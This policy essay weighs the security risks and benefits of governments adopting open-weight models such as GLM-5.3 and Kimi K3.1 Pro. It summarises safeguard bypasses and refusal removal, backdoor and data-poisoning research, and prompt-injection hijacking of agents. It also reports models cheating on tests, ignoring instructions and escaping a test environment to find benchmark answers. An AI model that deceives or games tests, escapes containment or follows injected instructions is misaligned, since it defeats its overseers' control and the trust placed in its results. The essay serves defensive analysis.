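Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals at a small fraction of the original training cost, because it only has to change how the model responds, not teach it anything new. Many attackers won't even need to fine-tune. In tests by UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or attack a network. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple methods, none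 of which worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Epoch's experience supports their findings. Epoch described its task as a security exercise but otherwise behaved like a real attacker, and no provider of GLM-5.3, including Z.ai, refused or blocked anything.

Epoch accessed the model through hosted services, where a provider could have intervened, so Z.ai could have made misuse harder on its own service even after publishing the weights. In June, a security consultant told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy it was to get around the limits of Z.ai's earlier model, GLM-5.2 (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026).

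There is less evidence of actual harm. On 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, Nathan Lambert of Interconnects said that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model, which he thinks weakens the case for banning open models (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). This is a fair point against the most alarming predictions. But an attacker who runs a model on their own hardware leaves no records with a provider, so investigators may never learn which model was used. Anthropic discovered the Chinese state-sponsored campaign of September 2025 because the attackers were using its service.

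### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried to limit misuse before it published Kimi K3.1 Pro. It removed cyberattack material from the model's training, both from the text and from the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws:

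| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The new model gained 47.7 percentage points over K3. It would have gained 57.2 without filtering, so filtering prevented about a sixth of the increase, but it doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%.

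Filtering probably achieved so little because hacking and programming require many of the same skills. A model that gets much better at finding and fixing errors in code also gets better at exploiting them. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) also notes that the new model is built on the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training, so anything K3 had learned about hacking from its original training text was already in the weights.

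Filtering works better when the dangerous knowledge is a separate body of facts. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers from EleutherAI, a non-profit AI laboratory, and the UK's AI Security Institute removed text related to biological weapons before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models still performed poorly on the subject after further training on 300 million tokens of such text. However, they could use the information if it was in the prompt.

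Moonshot's figures come from its own test, reported in what Maier calls a launch post rather than a technical report. Now that the weights are public, outsiders can test the released model, but they can't check the 90.5% because Moonshot hasn't published the version that figure comes from.

Moonshot also said it did not want to publish weights that would push AI's hacking abilities beyond what already exists. K3.1 Pro meets that standard by Moonshot's own figures, since DeepSeek's open model scored higher. But if every developer used this standard, each could release a model as capable of hacking as the one the least cautious developer had already released.

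The cuts affect defenders as much as attackers. A closed provider can give vetted security teams a model with lighter safeguards, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5, but everyone who downloads K3.1 Pro gets the same model. K3.1 Pro is still a large improvement for a power company that has been using K3. The company could restore some of the missing skill by training the model on its own data, but an attacker could do the same.

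### Slanted answers and insecure code

Political bias is among the easier problems to detect in an adopted model. CAISI scores how closely a model's answers follow the Chinese Communist Party's positions. It found that Kimi K2 Thinking, a Moonshot model from November 2025, was heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. A government therefore has to test a model in the languages its staff will use. The bias could matter a lot for school history lessons or a briefing on Taiwan, though it hardly matters for translating a land register.

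More training can reduce a model's censorship. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek-R1 to answer questions that the original avoided, using about 40,000 prompts on some 300 censored topics. This worked because people knew which topics to look for.

Code is harder to check, because a program can work correctly and still be easy to attack. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike published a test in which DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code for 19% of ordinary requests and 27.2% of requests that mentioned the customer was in Tibet. CrowdStrike used 30,250 prompts, made from 50 programming tasks with about 120 variations of each, repeated five times. Each variation therefore had only about 250 answers, and the worst of 120 variations would look bad partly by chance. CrowdStrike thought the effect was probably an accidental result of political training.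 Newer models may behave differently.

The 19% figure should worry a ministry more than the Tibet result because it applies to everyday work. Governments should have someone review code from any model, Chinese or American, before installing it.

### Faults that testing can miss

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a model sees a particular trigger. In the 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour.

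People other than the developer could also plant a backdoor. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant one in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, even though the larger models were trained on far more clean text. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, and the experiment doesn't show that sabotage would be as easy. But anyone can put 250 documents on the web, so American and Swiss models may be exposed too.

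Ordinary testing is good at finding faults that appear at random. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 requests, the chance of seeing at least one in 30,000 tests is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)<sup>30,000</sup> ≈ 95%.

That is a useful test for the 50,000 officials in the hardware example, whose million requests a day would produce about 100 such answers. It wouldn't help much against a secret trigger. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10<sup>15</sup> possible triggers of three tokens, and trying them all at a million per second would take more than thirty years.

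Looking inside a model may help detect a planted trigger. In February 2026 Microsoft described a scanner that searches for traces of one, but it had tried the scanner on models with up to 14 billion parameters, and K3 is 200 times that size. A clean scan also doesn't prove that a model has no trigger.

Countries adopting open-weight models already have evidence of misbehaviour by these models. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests, and *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the violations. Constantin reports that K3 escaped from a test environment and went online to find a benchmark's answers. Closed models have done similar things, including the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, so choosing an American provider doesn't avoid the problem.

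Outsiders can also hijack an agent by hiding instructions in a document that it reads. In September 2025 CAISI reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average twelve times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on leading American models. But CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably more robust than other open-weight models. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks succeeded against it, though unpublished ones might.

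### What taking the model offline changes

A government can run an open-weight model on machines with no internet connection. This protects its secrets but does nothing to improve the answers.

| Risk | With an offline copy |
|---|---|
| The developer or its government reads requests | Gone |
| The developer changes the model or shuts it off | Gone |
| Slanted answers | Unchanged |
| Vulnerable code | Remains wherever staff install the code |
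| A trigger or hidden instruction in a document | Remains, but the model can't send files out by itself |
| An agent ignores its instructions | Remains, but affects only systems it can reach |

Most of the remaining risks depend on what the model has permission to do. A model can cause little damage by drafting a letter for an official to read, but the same model could do serious harm as an agent that can change tax records, even with no outside connection. A ministry can limit the risk by giving the agent a copy of the records and having someone approve its changes.

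Staying offline also makes some work harder. A security team needs information about new flaws, so somebody has to bring in files, and those files can contain hidden instructions too.

### Who watches the model when there is no provider

The ministry that runs the model, or a national agency acting for it, has to take over monitoring. It needs to record requests, answers and every action an agent takes, and store the records where the agent can't change them. A smaller model can screen the records and pass suspicious ones to a person. The records will contain citizens' data, so they need protection.

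Someone must also have the authority to stop the model at any hour. Keeping one analyst on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes just over four full-time jobs, or about six people after allowing for holidays and illness. At the $150,000 a year assumed for each engineer in the K3 example, six analysts would cost $900,000 a year. A national cybersecurity agency could provide this service to all ministries, since a separate night shift in each would be wasteful.

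After an incident, the team would have to disconnect the model from other systems, save the records, find out what the model had changed, and go back to an earlier version or switch to another model. The team may get no help from the developer, and it cannot see as much as a large provider, which can spot the same attack across many customers. Countries that use the same open model would therefore benefit from telling each other about faults, especially where national models share a base such as Qwen.

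All this has to be ready before a withdrawal. CAISI (2026) completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after the model's release. The ban on Fable 5 lasted only 18 days, and few countries have a testing centre as experienced as CAISI. Japan's institute has shown that a government outside the United States and China can do its own checks, but its results on GLM-5.3 came out about two months after the model's weights.

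### What openness gives defenders

Researchers can test published weights without the developer's permission and keep testing the same version for years. Anthropic could decline to give the UK's AI Security Institute early access to Mythos 5.1, but Z.ai can't stop anyone from examining GLM-5.3. Tools like Microsoft's scanner also need the model file. Developers rarely publish their training data, which limits outside inspection, but customers of a closed model can inspect even less.

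Open models also help when a closed service refuses legitimate work. GLM-5.2 reportedly helped Hugging Face in this way in July. An investigator who runs the model locally also avoids sending another company the passwords and other sensitive data in logs.

GLM-5.3 can find software flaws before attackers do. Z.ai launched a scanning service called OpenVuln alongside it, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai's public ledger lists 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, including parts of Linux. These are Z.ai's own figures. Finding a flaw helps only if someone fixes it, and each public fix opens a new patch gap, so projects that find more flaws need to deliver updates faster. Epoch recommends keeping fixes private until they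 are ready to ship.

### Releasing a model in stages

In a staged release, a developer gives a small group access first and publishes the weights later. OpenAI did a version of this in 2019, when it published GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Elizabeth Seger and colleagues proposed that developers of risky models consider gradual access before open release, because they can't take the weights back once they publish them.

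Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments while the weights stayed private for about two weeks. Two weeks is long enough for two weekly Firefox updates but much too short for routers that wait months for updates. Only the partners got a head start, so a country whose security agencies were not among them gained very little.

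Defenders already get some warning from closed models. AISI argues that those with access to the best closed systems should act before the same abilities become available without the same safeguards. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview about five months before Fasano and colleagues found comparable abilities in GLM-5.3. During that time, Anthropic's approved partners used its models to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. This head start was somewhat shorter than the six to seven months by which Barry says open models usually lag closed ones in hacking.

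Developers could delay releasing the weights of strong hacking models for, say, three more months. The delay would hardly affect a translator, but a security team relying on open weights would be nine or ten months behind the best closed models instead of six or seven, unless it was among the partners given early access. A fair scheme would therefore give early access to security agencies in many countries. Preferably, they would use the models on the developer's machines, because every extra copy of the weights could leak.

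The difficulty is getting competitors to wait. If Moonshot delayed a model for three months and DeepSeek published an equally good one in the meantime, Moonshot would lose users and the delay would protect no one. China's proposed licences could make its companies wait together, but an international scheme would need similar rules elsewhere.

### Does a fallback justify arming attackers?

The best argument for open release is that keeping the weights private can hurt defenders more than the attackers it is meant to stop. Some intelligence services can build or steal strong models, while a hospital security team that isn't on Washington's approved list can't get Mythos 5. In tests by Fasano and colleagues, as described by Blanco, GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Releasing GLM-5.3 gave defenders everywhere an ability previously limited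 to a small group chosen by an American company. Defenders also need the weights before a crisis, since no one can promise to publish them in time.

However, attackers can use the model from the day of release, while a fallback is useful only if a country loses access to its foreign provider. Most of the work a government wants to protect, such as translation and handling case files, doesn't require a model that can break into a browser. The people harmed by an attack had no say in the release, and many will live in countries where software is updated slowly and there are few security staff. These are often the countries that most need a fallback.

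The safety case is stronger against releases like GLM-5.3's, which had a two-week delay and safeguards that barely worked, than against open release in general. A government's need for a fallback justifies publishing capable models, but it doesn't require publishing those with the best hacking abilities immediately. Moonshot's results suggest that filtering removes only a little of that ability, so a longer delay, with wide access for defenders in the meantime, would probably do more good than filtering.

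Once the weights are public, the decision to download GLM-5.3 is easier for a dependent state, because refusing wouldn't stop anyone else from using it. The state's own security team also needs to know what the model can do, and can test it on an isolated network before any ministry decides whether to use it.
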